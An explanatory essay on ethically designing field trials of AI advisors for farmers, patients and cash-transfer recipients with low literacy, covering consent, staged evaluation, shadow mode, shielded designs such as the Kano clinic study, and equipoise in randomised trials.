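# Ethical design of field trials for AI advisors used by people with low literacy

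## What a field trial of an AI advisor is, and what low literacy changes

An AI advisor is a system, usually built on a large language model, that gives people advice on farming, health or money, directly or through a worker such as a nurse. A field trial is a planned test of such a system in which real people may act on the advice in their own lives or work. Governments, charities, companies and universities run these trials in low- and middle-income countries, and many participants have low literacy, meaning a limited ability to read and write. The ethical design of a trial covers what its organisers owe participants before, during and after the test.

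A hypothetical rice farmer in south-east India speaks Telugu and cannot read. She finds insects on her crop, phones a voice assistant, describes what she sees and asks what to spray. A synthetic voice names a pesticide and an amount per litre of water. She buys it on credit, mixes it and sprays. Services like this exist. In *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, Babu and Ramadugo describe one that the start-up Farm Vaidya built for Telugu speakers, and they warn that a wrong pesticide dose can make a farmer lose the entire crop. During development, the system sometimes gave wrong doses or skipped a question that a trained adviser would have asked first. One of the two writers is the company's chief executive, who had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

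### What a field trial adds to a laboratory test

Farm Vaidya's developers chose their language model using a set of more than 5,000 agricultural questions and answers covering over 100 crops. Such a test measures how often a model correctly answers clear written questions, but farmers ask their questions aloud. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) describes a call to the kind of system that five teams built for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Software turns the caller's speech into text and translates it into English. The system fetches outside data, such as a weather forecast, and a language model writes an answer from a store of farming documents. More software translates the answer back and reads it aloud, five to eight seconds after the caller stops speaking.

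A mistake near the start of that chain carries through to every later step. In one of the Hindi services, a common pronunciation of "mushroom" came out in English as "mosquitoes", so the farmer got an answer to the wrong question. The open-source speech recognition that Farm Vaidya first tried had error rates of 50% or more with dialect, slang and farm noise.

Farmers also leave details out of their questions. For a Bengali test set, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026), in *KrishokChat*, gathered 1,000 real questions from farmers, 300 of them in field interviews, and found them short, colloquial and often incomplete. The same symptom words fit many crops, so an automatic search often returned a fluent passage about the wrong one. The team separately gave six models clean questions about treatments, together with the correct official text. Between 4% and 7% of the answers still contained a chemical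 recommendation that the text did not support. These models were mostly small or cheap, and the best systems of late 2026 may well do better, but anyone running a free telephone line for millions of callers has a strong reason to use a cheap model.

The result also depends on whether the farmer understands the answer, believes it, has the money to follow it, and measures the dose correctly. Collis and colleagues report that in a survey of more than 800 farmers who had used the five advisors in Kenya and Bihar, a third did not find the information easy to understand. Of those who had not applied the advice, half blamed missing supplies or lack of money. Nobody could have predicted either figure from a set of test questions, or used one to find out whether harvests improved. In November 2025 the teams were still preparing to measure harvests.

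Developers gain the useful knowledge in the field, which is also where the AI's mistakes can first harm people. The farmer carries the debt and may lose the crop. People who breathe the spray or eat the rice share the risk, though they never joined the trial. The developer receives only an error report, and only if someone notices the error. Shielded designs, which are trials on real cases where the AI's advice cannot affect what the participant receives, provide part of this knowledge at much less risk. In shadow mode, for example, developers run the AI on real cases and log its output without showing it to anyone who could act on it.

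### Low literacy is one limitation among several

UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women. In sub-Saharan Africa, 68.7% of adults could read and write that year, according to the World Bank series in FRED's *Literacy Rate, Adult Total for Developing Countries in Sub-Saharan Africa*. The standard is low, since people count as literate if they can read and write a short, simple statement about everyday life. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* cautions that meeting it does not show that someone can follow written health instructions or fill in a job application. An unknown share of the 68.7% would therefore be unable to follow a four-page consent form, and a trial that screens people only by asking whether they can read will miss them.

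Low literacy often occurs alongside low digital, health or financial literacy, but it is distinct from them. Digital literacy is skill with devices and online services. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines health literacy as the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. Financial literacy is an understanding of concepts such as interest, repayment and risk. A market trader who cannot read may price credit better than a graduate who doesn't know when a small child's fever becomes dangerous. Reading ability also depends on the script. Women in South Asia are less likely than men to be able to read text messages in the Latin alphabet, according to the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025 figure list* (2025), so a woman may own a phone and read her own script but still be unable to read a message from the trial team.

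The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A voice line removes the need to read a screen, but it does not help a caller tell a sound medical answer from a bad one, and its fluent speech may make that harder. GSMA's *Agronomic advisory enhanced by AI* describes a voice service from the company Farmerline that runs on basic phones in 27 languages and so reaches farmers who cannot read at all. Reaching them is a real achievement, but it also means that the people exposed to the advisor's mistakes now include those least able to use the ordinary protections against them.

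Few field trials have measured literacy, so most evidence on this point is indirect. In the Kenya and Bihar survey, farmers with less education more often found the information hard to understand. But 30% of the sample held a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification, a far larger share than among smallholders generally, so the overall figure of one in three who found it hard to understand may well be too low for the farmers these services are meant to reach.

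### Protections that assume a reader

Low literacy most clearly affects written consent. A participant who can read may go through the form slowly, keep a copy and show it to a relative. One who cannot read depends on what the person reading it aloud includes and stresses, and cannot check the form alone when a question comes up a week later. Researchers have developed spoken and witnessed alternatives, but these have their own problems.

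On-screen warnings can't reach someone on a telephone call, and a spoken warning is over in seconds. Even people who can read get limited help from such notices. In an experiment reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people recruited online how far they trusted language models for health information. Among participants who saw only a standard disclaimer, those with the least understanding of the technology trusted it most and were the most confident about when to rely on it. Fuller explanations of the risks lowered trust but did not make people more confident in deciding when reliance was appropriate. These participants could read, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for farmers using a voice line. If it does, a better warning might simply make a farmer doubt all the advice she gets, including correct advice about doses.

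A careful user can also check the answer against another source. Someone who can read might catch the advisor's mistake by checking the dose on the pesticide container, but the farmer in the example cannot. Searching the web also takes reading, as well as digital skills. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a finding by Aslett and colleagues that people with lower digital literacy were especially prone to meeting unreliable results when they checked claims online. The farmer can still ask someone, but Collis and colleagues report that India has fewer than one government farm adviser for every 750 farmers, and Kenya fewer than one for every 1,000. With so few advisers, the people left to ask are neighbours and the shopkeeper who sells the pesticide.

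A written complaints procedure excludes people who cannot write. Complaining also takes technical knowledge, because a farmer must first suspect that the advice was wrong, and drought, bad seed or a different pest could equally explain a dead crop. Farmerline's software analyses call transcripts and passes a case to a human helpline agent when it detects negative feeling or a topic that needs more help. This could catch a frustrated caller, but a caller who believes a wrong dose is correct will sound content. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a trial did no harm.

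### Clinical research ethics

Trials of AI advisors draw on three traditions, each with its own view of what must happen before people are exposed to what is being tested. The strictest developed in medicine, in response to abuses by researchers. It rests on respect for persons (people decide for themselves whether to take part), a favourable balance of risk and benefit, and a fair distribution of both. Its best-known statement is the Declaration of Helsinki, adopted by the World Medical Association in 1964 and last revised in 2024. Under the Declaration, researchers need adequate laboratory evidence, an assessment of foreseeable risks and a written protocol. An independent ethics committee must approve the protocol before the research begins, and every participant capable of giving consent must freely agree to take part.

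The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki changed its treatment of vulnerability, which directly affects research with people who cannot read. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) compares the old and new wording. The 2013 text described some groups as "particularly vulnerable" and prescribed protection for them. The new text refers to people "in a situation of more vulnerability" because of factors that may be fixed or depend on context. When such people have distinctive health needs, researchers must now weigh the harms of excluding them against the harms of including them. The working group made the change because it found that the old wording had made exclusion the default, which had deepened inequality.

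Neither vulnerability paragraph mentions literacy, but the new wording suits low literacy better than the old. A farmer who cannot read is at a much greater disadvantage with a paper form than in conversation, so the organisers create part of her vulnerability and can remove it. The revision also counts against testing only on educated people. An advisor that works for graduates in Nairobi may fail the callers it was built for, and nobody would find out until after its general release. However, research with people in situations of particular vulnerability must respond to their health needs, and they must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include them only if the research could not be done with a less vulnerable group, or if excluding them would perpetuate their disadvantage.

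The revision also added a passage on community engagement. Researchers should engage with participants and their communities before, during and after the research, and enable them to share their priorities and take part in the design. Some commenters wanted to add the words "where feasible", but the working group declined in order to send a strong signal.

### Development economics and the randomised trial

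Economists who study poverty rely heavily on the randomised controlled trial, or RCT. Researchers decide by chance who receives the advisor and who receives a comparison, such as the existing telephone helpline. Each group is called an arm of the trial. Chance matters because farmers who choose to use an AI advisor probably differ from those who don't. They may be richer, younger or keener to experiment. With enough people, random assignment evens out such differences on average, so researchers can attribute a gap between the arms at harvest to the advisor, within a margin of statistical error.

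Farmers talk to each other, so advice given to one soon reaches others. Researchers therefore often run cluster trials, which assign whole groups by chance, such as villages or all of one clinician's patients. This keeps the trial arms separate, but it may involve people whom nobody individually asked to take part, especially where an intermediary (a clinician, community health worker or farm adviser) stands between the AI and the person affected.

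Results that come in before a trial ends are called interim data, and they create a new duty to consider whether the trial should continue as planned. Medical trials usually begin from equipoise, meaning that informed people are uncertain which arm is better, and interim data can end that uncertainty. For that reason, many clinical trials have a data and safety monitoring board, an independent group that reviews the data as they accumulate and can recommend changing, pausing or ending the trial. The board watches for serious adverse events, meaning deaths, hospital admissions and comparably grave events, whether or not the intervention caused them. Organisers may also set stopping rules in advance, which are conditions under which they will pause or end the trial.

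Before a trial, economists typically enter its design in a public registry, often with a pre-analysis plan that states the hypotheses and the methods for testing them. Registration makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a flattering result. It protects the study's readers more than the farmers who take part, whose protection depends on separate ethical review.

Trials involving AI were on track to make up one in five new registrations in two economics registries in 2026, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier, according to *AI RCTs Are Booming* by the Center for Global Development (CGD), a research institute. CGD searched the registries for AI-related terms, so its count includes trials of AI in schools and offices as well as advisors for farmers and patients. The count leaves out trials registered only elsewhere and covers only part of 2026. The AI share was lower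 in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones, but it was rising just as steeply.

### Software testing, and why one tool fits all three

Software companies often release an early version of a product, watch what users do, and change it. In an A/B test, they show two versions to randomly chosen users and keep the one that does better, which is effectively an RCT. They usually need only their own judgement that the product is ready before releasing it, and users often consent by tapping to accept the terms of service. Collis and colleagues recommend this approach to builders of farm advisors under the heading "Deploy early", because real use reveals problems that development does not. The argument is sound for some problems, as the mosquito example shows, but much weaker when the problem is a wrong dose that has already been applied to a field.

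Devex's *AI for agriculture* reports that FarmerChat, an advisor that the non-profit Digital Green designed for low-literacy users, had passed one million downloads and 10 million queries by early 2026. It is one of the five advisors whose effect on harvests had yet to be measured a few months earlier. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes how researchers are watching farmers in India and Kenya use FarmerChat in the field to see where they get confused.

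The same advisor can fall under several research traditions, depending on how it is tested. If Digital Green compared two versions of an answer on its own users, that would be product testing. If a university randomly assigned villages to FarmerChat and measured yields, that would be development economics. If FarmerChat also advised on treating pesticide poisoning and the trial measured patients' recovery, that would be medical research. Since 2024 the Declaration of Helsinki has addressed every individual, team and organisation involved in medical research, so a software firm testing a health advisor can no longer treat the Declaration as a matter only for doctors. But its working group considered widening the text from "medical" to "health" research and decided against it, partly because health research is so broad. A farmer who follows a wrong answer can be poisoned while spraying pesticide,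 yet a trial that measures only her harvest is not medical research in any ordinary sense, and a company running it as a product test may never have to show anyone a protocol.

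## Testing an advisor before anyone acts on its advice

Even when a company doesn't have to show anyone its protocol, its staff decide how much to find out about an advisor before a farmer or patient can act on its advice, and they can find out a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart drugs, describes six stages that run from tests on old records, through silent running on live cases, to a randomised trial and continued surveillance. Organisers of trials for people with low literacy can follow a similar sequence. Each step brings people a little closer to being affected by the AI's mistakes, and a bad enough result at one step should stop the team from taking the next.

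| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | What should block the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-scored test questions | Gaps in knowledge and common wrong answers | What people will really ask, and how they will put it | Any dangerous answer, or too few questions to support the safety claim |
| Deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers | Serious failures that routine questions rarely trigger | How often those failures will happen in use | A dangerous answer that an ordinary user could plausibly trigger |
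| Shadow mode | Failures on real cases, such as missing data, misheard speech and slow replies | How anyone responds to the advice | More dangerous answers than the agreed limit, overall or in any one language group |
| Shielded design | Whether the advice improves a worker's decisions about real people | Whether participants follow the advice, and what happens to them | Worse decisions, or no benefit that could justify the added risk |
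| Supervised use | Whether participants understand and follow advice that a competent person has checked | How the advisor performs without the checker | Checkers who often have to correct dangerous answers, or who miss planted ones |
| Independent use | What people do with unchecked advice and, given a comparison group, what it does to health, harvests or income | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large | Harm, or no measurable benefit (here the next step is general release) |

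Organisers should put numbers in the last column before they see any results, because a team that has already bought the handsets and hired the field staff will find reasons to call a bad result good enough.

Few organisations work through such a list in order. Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed teams that build AI tools for health, justice and public services, and found that most began with whatever worried them most. Cliniva, a women's health provider, wanted to know whether its patients would use a WhatsApp chatbot, so it took a prototype that "worked well enough" straight to them. Checking demand early makes sense, because months of testing are wasted if nobody wants the tool. But Cliniva could have learned whether women liked the chatbot without giving them unchecked medical advice, by sending them answers that a nurse had written or checked.

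### The Evaluation Playbook

Thirty experts in computer science, economics and other fields agreed on the practices in the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). The playbook has four levels, with a minimum for each.

- Level 1 covers the AI system: does it perform as intended? At a minimum, the team scores the system on two or three qualities, including at least one measure of safety, and agrees a pass mark before deployment. It builds a "golden dataset" of at least 30 to 50 varied user interactions and has experts review the system's answers to them.
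- Level 2 covers the product: do people use it and come back? The team logs use automatically, counts who uses the product once and who uses it repeatedly, talks to users, and tries out improvements in an A/B test.
- Level 3 covers the users: do they think, feel or act differently? The team measures the change in thinking or behaviour that matters most for its decisions, along with at least one early warning of harm. It combines usage data with a short survey and checks outside the platform that both reflect real life.
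- Level 4 covers impact: do health, learning or incomes improve? The team needs a comparison group, a sample large enough to show effects for groups such as women, a record of costs, and either one frozen version of the product or a small number of versions.

The levels sort tests by what the team measures, not by who bears the risk. Real users first take part at Level 2, where the team must at least measure whether they return, but no indicator of harm to them is compulsory until Level 3. Deliberate provocation is recommended at Level 1 but not required, and no level corresponds to shadow mode or a shielded design. A team could therefore meet the Level 1 minimum with 50 questions and then open a telephone line to the public.

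Digital Green's FarmerChat shows how far the levels can overlap in practice. The service had reached about 1.6 million farmers in six countries by the time the Center for Global Development published *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote. Extra training had raised the model's average recall (the share of the correct material that it retrieved) from 0.26 to just above 0.5 on one set of crop questions, with less progress on some crops. Low recall mostly means omissions, which may be harmless. Still, about seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had taken practical action on their farms because of the advice, so people were acting on it well before the developers considered the model finished.

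### What fifty clean answers prove

Suppose that an advisor gives a dangerous answer to a fraction *p* of questions, and that a team tests it on *n* questions drawn independently from those that users will ask. The chance that all *n* answers are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably possible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the upper 95% bound on the failure rate after *n* cases with no failures.

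If an advisor gives 30 test answers and none is dangerous, the 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is about 10%. With 50 safe answers, the bound is about 6%. An advisor that answers one question in 17 dangerously would still pass a 50-question test without a dangerous answer about one time in twenty. If 1,000 farmers then asked it ten questions each, a 6% failure rate would mean 600 dangerous answers. The true rate may be far lower, perhaps zero, but the team has no evidence that it is. The team needs 300 safe answers to lower the bound to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. If one of 50 answers is dangerous, the bound rises to about 9%.

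The rule's bound is also usually too low, because its assumptions rarely hold for a golden dataset. Staff choose the questions by hand instead of drawing them at random. Ten questions about the same maize pest aren't ten independent cases. Engineers adjust the system until it passes, so a pass on the same questions then proves very little. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every dangerous answer. If they notice only half, the bound after 50 apparently clean answers doubles to about 12%.

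A small test set is still useful. Engineers can rerun 50 questions after every change and catch a gross fault within minutes. If the team fills the set with the most dangerous situations it can think of, a failure is enough to show that the advisor is unsafe. But passing a set of 30 to 50 items does not show that an advisor is safe, so a safety measure computed on the minimum dataset should not by itself justify deployment.

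### Where the questions come from

A larger set is affordable for an organisation that plans to advise a million people, though expensive for a small charity. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 7,143 spoken questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts. Experts then scored answers to 506 of them from five language models and local clinicians. The raters cost $9.17 per assessment, so having one expert assess each of 3,000 answers would cost about $27,500.

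Every model outscored the clinicians. The best beat local general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale, though the raters seemed to favour long, structured answers over the clinicians' brief ones. The result is good evidence that the models knew enough medicine but weaker evidence that they were safe, since a model can average 4.5 out of 5 and still give a few lethal answers. The researchers had also trained the health workers to include the patient's age, symptoms and history in each question. A live advisor would have had to answer even the 1,534 questions, more than a fifth of the total, that nurses discarded because they lacked information, did not follow the training or were inaudible.

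Even a complete question can leave out facts about the person asking that make the answer unsafe. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated roughly one in five as high-risk. When the judge was also given what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness, about one in four of the conversations that had looked safe now looked unsafe for that user. No clinician checked the scores, and the participants were paid online workers who could read and type, so the exact rates may not carry over to a voice line in a village, though the problem surely does. For example, a reference set of isolated questions will mark "eat less and exercise more" as correct even when it is bad advice because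 the caller is pregnant.

Testers who try to provoke bad answers, which software firms call red-teaming, should imitate ordinary callers, such as a mother who leaves out her child's weight or a farmer who measures pesticide in bottle caps. Red-teaming usually imitates an attacker, but people who phone a farm or health line are seldom trying to trick it. Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, wrote questions of this ordinary kind about malaria, tuberculosis and sickle cell disease. In one, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether he can stop treatment. The question invites a yes, but stopping early encourages drug resistance. The team used Nigeria's national guidelines to list forbidden statements beforehand, so raters did not have to decide from scratch whether telling him to stop was harmful. When testers find a dangerous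 answer, they should have the fault fixed and then try new wordings, since the repair may cover only the phrase that exposed it.

### The participants' own language and voice

If a team runs all of these tests in typed English, the results will overstate how good the advisor is. Oladimeji and colleagues asked six models matched questions in English and Hausa, and two Hausa speakers scored the 128 answers from 2 (correct) down to −1 (actively harmful). Five of the models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, as a rural clinic might need. Their average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, and one sometimes replied in Swahili, an unrelated language. The sixth, a much larger commercial model, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75 and gave no harmful answers in either language. Rutunda and colleagues likewise found that four models' scores fell by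 an average of only 0.15 points on a five-point scale in Kinyarwanda, while a fifth model, built for medicine, produced unusable text.

A strong model may therefore cope well with an African language. Problems arise when a team tests a strong model in English and then deploys a cheap one in Hausa. The Hausa sample is tiny, and newer small models have probably improved, but teams can avoid the problem with little effort by testing the model that participants will get, in the language they will use.

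The two Hausa raters disagreed 22 times over whether an answer was harmful, and nearly all of these disagreements concerned a garbled or evasive reply to an emergency. One rater called such replies harmful because the patient would not learn that she needed a hospital, while the other saw nothing harmful in the words. Under the original ratings, 38% of the small models' answers were harmful in Hausa and 5% in English. The team then settled the disputed cases by counting a failure to convey urgent advice in an emergency as harmful, but not unintelligible text in other situations. This lowered the Hausa figure to 25%. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, describes a related scoring problem. Models often fail to help with a dangerous request because their text is too broken to be useful, and counting every non-answer as a refusal makes them look safer than they are. The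 trial team should score a garbled answer as dangerous when it responds to an emergency, such as a mother asking about a child who can no longer drink.

Typed Hausa is still easier for software to process than spoken Hausa. Engineers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of words the software replaces, drops or adds, as a share of the words spoken. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 openly available models on 39 African languages, and the most accurate had a median word error rate of about one third. Software built for the region can do better. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) found that the best system averaged 24% on unscripted speech in 14 languages, against 32% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three researchers work for Intron Health, which built the best system, although they tested every system under the same conditions.

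Averages like these are a poor guide for any one trial. The Intron system got 7% of words wrong in Kinyarwanda and 35% in Fulani, where Gemini got 73% wrong. One large open model had an error rate of 25% on mostly scripted Hausa and 50% on spontaneous Hausa. In sentences that contained a number, even the best system's error rate was 20%, but that figure counts every wrong word in the sentence. It doesn't show how often "fifteen" became "fifty", an error that matters to a farmer mixing pesticide. Awobade and colleagues also removed about a tenth of the recordings in their two largest collections because the audio or its transcript was faulty, whereas a trial will get plenty of bad audio from callers in windy fields.

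Rutunda and colleagues started from spoken questions, but they told the health workers to record in a quiet place, and linguists corrected the transcripts. Their scores therefore apply to the medical content and not to the voice channel. A trial team has to test that channel with recordings made on the phones and in the places and dialects that participants will use, and with separate results for each dialect and for women and men. It also has to test whether listeners understand the spoken answers. If they cannot correctly repeat a dose they have just heard, the advisor has failed, even if its written answer was correct.

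### Shadow mode

Shadow mode, which medical researchers often call a silent trial, tests the advisor on real cases instead of prepared questions. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants that scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 on new patients, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The mix of ages and of left and right blockages was different among the new patients, and the image format had changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. No child had received worse care in the meantime, because no clinician had seen the predictions.

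Silent running also tests whether the advisor receives the information it needs and answers in time, as *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that developers of AI Consult, a tool for Kenyan clinicians, learned only after deployment that slow clinic systems were delaying its feedback.

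Testing an advisor in shadow mode requires someone to establish the right answer, and many teams skip this step. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the AI's output against what was wrong with the patient. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that there are no formal guidelines for silent trials.

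Shadow mode for an AI farm advisor requires an existing advice service, such as a helpline. Developers can feed the helpline's calls to the AI, keep its answers from the human adviser and the farmer, and later ask an agronomist to compare them with the adviser's answers. The comparison is imperfect because only the human adviser can ask follow-up questions. Where no such service exists, the team must go directly to a shielded design.

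### The Kano study

The fullest example of a shielded design comes from two private clinics in Kano, a large city in northern Nigeria. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, enrolled 660 consenting patients between January and May 2025. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma and are often the main provider in rural public clinics. The worker took a history, examined the patient and drafted a plan covering diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model commented on the draft, and the worker then wrote a second version, adopting only the advice he or she agreed with.

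The patient heard neither version of the worker's plan, because the researchers had trained the workers to say nothing about diagnosis or treatment. A physician then saw the patient afresh, ordered tests, prescribed treatment and discharged the patient as usual. Research staff also offered eligible patients with relevant symptoms extra tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. They ran these over the next day or two so that the results would not influence the physician, who later reviewed them and marked patients for follow-up where needed. Finally, the physician rated the worker's two plans without being told which one the AI had influenced.

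Because of an error in the record system, physicians initially always saw the unassisted plan first. The researchers fixed the error and used the physicians' ratings only for the 491 patients who came afterwards.

With the AI's help, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. They reported after 95% of consultations that it had helped them give better care. However, the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and AI assistance reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a reduction of about four points to an increase of about two. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share that left out a needed care instruction fell by 2.2 points from 41%, but assisted plans contained more useless tests. There was weak evidence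 that assistance made the very worst plans less common.

Laboratory results also did not support the workers' enthusiasm. The AI's comments led workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 tests for urinary infection, and one of each came back positive. They dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the model had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug. Across the three conditions, the match between illness and treatment did not measurably improve.

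This was partly because the advice was mixed in quality. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. By GPT-5's classification, 53% of them would have moved the plan closer to the physician's and 35% further away. The workers followed about a third of the suggestions and chose the better ones only slightly more often than chance. When the researchers gave the model the physician's record of the symptoms, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan, so sparse notes were not the main cause.

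The researchers then had three senior doctors from a university and its teaching hospital review the written notes of 59 patients. These doctors judged that AI assistance cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. The physicians who had met these patients saw a drop of 4 points, from 93%, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers had chosen cases where the physicians had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the assisted and unassisted plans, so neither figure describes patients in general.

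The reviewers and physicians disagreed mainly about people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted workers to treat it, and the reviewers valued that more than the physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have judged the long-term danger better, but the physicians had talked to the patients and may have known that they had not come for a new daily pill and would not keep taking one. Nobody can tell which group was right without following the patients for years. The comparison does show that a panel reading notes can find a clear benefit where the doctors who saw the patients find almost none. Many evaluations rely only on reading notes, which is cheaper.

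### What the protection costs

Every patient in Kano had two consultations, and the second required a physician. The clinics already employed physicians, but rural posts, where such an advisor might matter most, often have none. A farming version would need an agronomist to visit each field and give the farmer the advice she follows, and government farm advisers are scarce in India and Kenya. Organisers can reduce the experts' workload by sampling, since a few hundred cases are enough to detect a large effect. The patients in Kano gave up some time but received a physician's care, which was better than usual at the smaller of the two clinics, where health workers see most patients.

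A shielded design also changes what the trial measures. The Kano workers knew that researchers were watching and that their plans would not be used. No patient was demanding an antibiotic, and the workers had no reason to sell one to earn money for the clinic. The study ran in the dry season, when only 2.6% of patients tested positive for malaria, so it showed little about how the AI performs when malaria is common. The researchers did not report literacy, and because patients never heard the AI's advice, the study could not show whether someone who cannot read a prescription would have followed it correctly. Even 660 patients are too few to rule out rare disasters. If no plan had been catastrophic, the rule of three would still have allowed a rate as high as one in 220.

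Even so, the protection was worthwhile. If the team had put the AI's advice straight into care and asked the workers how it went, the workers would have reported that the tool helped 95% of the time. The physicians' results show no sign of serious added harm, but they also don't show the expected benefit that would justify exposing patients to the advice. A team with a stronger model than the early-2025 prototype has good reason to expect better results and can repeat the design to check.

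### From supervised to independent use

Supervised use is the first stage in which participants receive the AI's advice, and a competent person must approve or correct it before they do. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this human-in-the-loop and contrasts it with human-on-the-loop, where the AI acts first and staff review some cases afterwards. With human-on-the-loop, a patient may take tablets on the AI's advice before anyone reviews it. A trial that relies on later review should therefore be classed as independent use, even if its organisers call it supervised.

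GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) describes a pilot of a ChatGPT-based chatbot in rural Rwanda. The charity gives people in extreme poverty one-time payments of about $1,000, and it offered recipients the chatbot on WhatsApp. Between November 2025 and April 2026, 832 people sent it 21,169 messages, voice notes, photos and menu taps. Staff tried out difficult questions before launch, set the chatbot to send people with dangerous problems to a call centre, and monitored conversations for signs of trouble.

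GiveDirectly had expected questions about spending plans, business ideas and its own programme. Recipients asked these, but they also asked why a child coughed at night, how to handle conflict with a spouse, and how many neighbours to be wary of. A reference set built around the intended uses would have contained none of these other questions. Some risky questions also sound harmless. One recipient asked which business brings quick profits. A reader put the same question to a commercial model, which suggested considering poultry. The reader pointed out that a flock could become a huge liability without disease treatment, housing and protection from theft. GiveDirectly replied that it had tested questions of this kind beforehand.

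The pilot also exposed weaknesses that earlier steps could have found without involving anyone's savings or sick children. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* reports that Kinyarwanda support was inconsistent and often poor, that the models knew little about villages, and that the voice function was slow and unreliable. It also calls voice notes the natural channel for people with lower literacy, so those recipients got the worst version of the service. The charity was still asking readers what standard of language support is "good enough" before release at scale. A trial's protocol should set that standard before users send their first message.

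GiveDirectly has been candid about all this but has published no figures on recipients' literacy or on how often voice notes failed. It plans next to compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot, and says it will not expand the service unless economic outcomes improve. An average improvement could still hide losses among people who depend on voice notes, unless the charity records who they are.

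## Choosing who gets the AI and what the others get

GiveDirectly's planned comparison will give some people cash but no chatbot. If the charity already knew that the chatbot helped, it would be withholding something useful just to measure its effect, and if it knew that the chatbot did damage, it would be harming everyone who received it. Many research ethicists therefore hold that researchers may randomly choose who receives an advisor only while informed people are uncertain which arm of the trial is better.

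### Whose uncertainty counts

The argument began in medicine, where a doctor owes each patient a treatment that the profession accepts as effective. A doctor who believes that drug A is better than drug B seems to break that duty by entering a patient in a trial that may randomly assign drug B. *What Role Should Equipoise Play in Experimental Development Economics?* (Picchio, 2025) traces how ethicists tried to solve this problem. In 1974 Charles Fried proposed that the doctor must be personally uncertain which treatment is better, but few doctors are, and early results would soon sway those who were. In 1987 Benjamin Freedman proposed clinical equipoise, which allows a trial to start if expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, even if every one of them has a firm preference. The trial must also be able to settle the disagreement, which rules out trials with too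 few patients because they use people and money without teaching anyone much.

Economists can't simply borrow the rule of clinical equipoise, because they are not their participants' doctors and nobody seriously doubts that a free mosquito net is good for the person who gets it. Some critics have used the rule to condemn development trials because the benefit is not in doubt. Picchio replies that economists are usually uncertain about something else, such as whether deworming tablets raise school attendance.

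He prefers a principle from the philosopher Douglas MacKay. MacKay argues that a government owes its residents the best proven policy that it can afford, sustain and carry out without violating anyone's rights. It may assign people to different policies at random if experts are uncertain how each policy in the trial compares with that best policy. MacKay calls this uncertainty policy equipoise. If an agency has no authority to introduce the best policy, his weaker version requires experts to be uncertain how each policy in the trial compares with the existing one.

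Picchio sets four requirements for a principle of this sort and argues that MacKay's meets them, with one amendment. First, the trial must be able to teach something, which is the condition Picchio adds to MacKay's wording. Second, someone must owe the participants fair treatment, as a doctor owes patients, and here the government has that duty. Third, the uncertainty must exist among development experts at large, including those who distrust randomised trials. Fourth, the principle must leave room for other useful research, such as a test of economic theory that gives participants more cash than any government could keep paying. MacKay's version leaves that room because he treats policy equipoise as sufficient, but not necessary, for random assignment to be fair.

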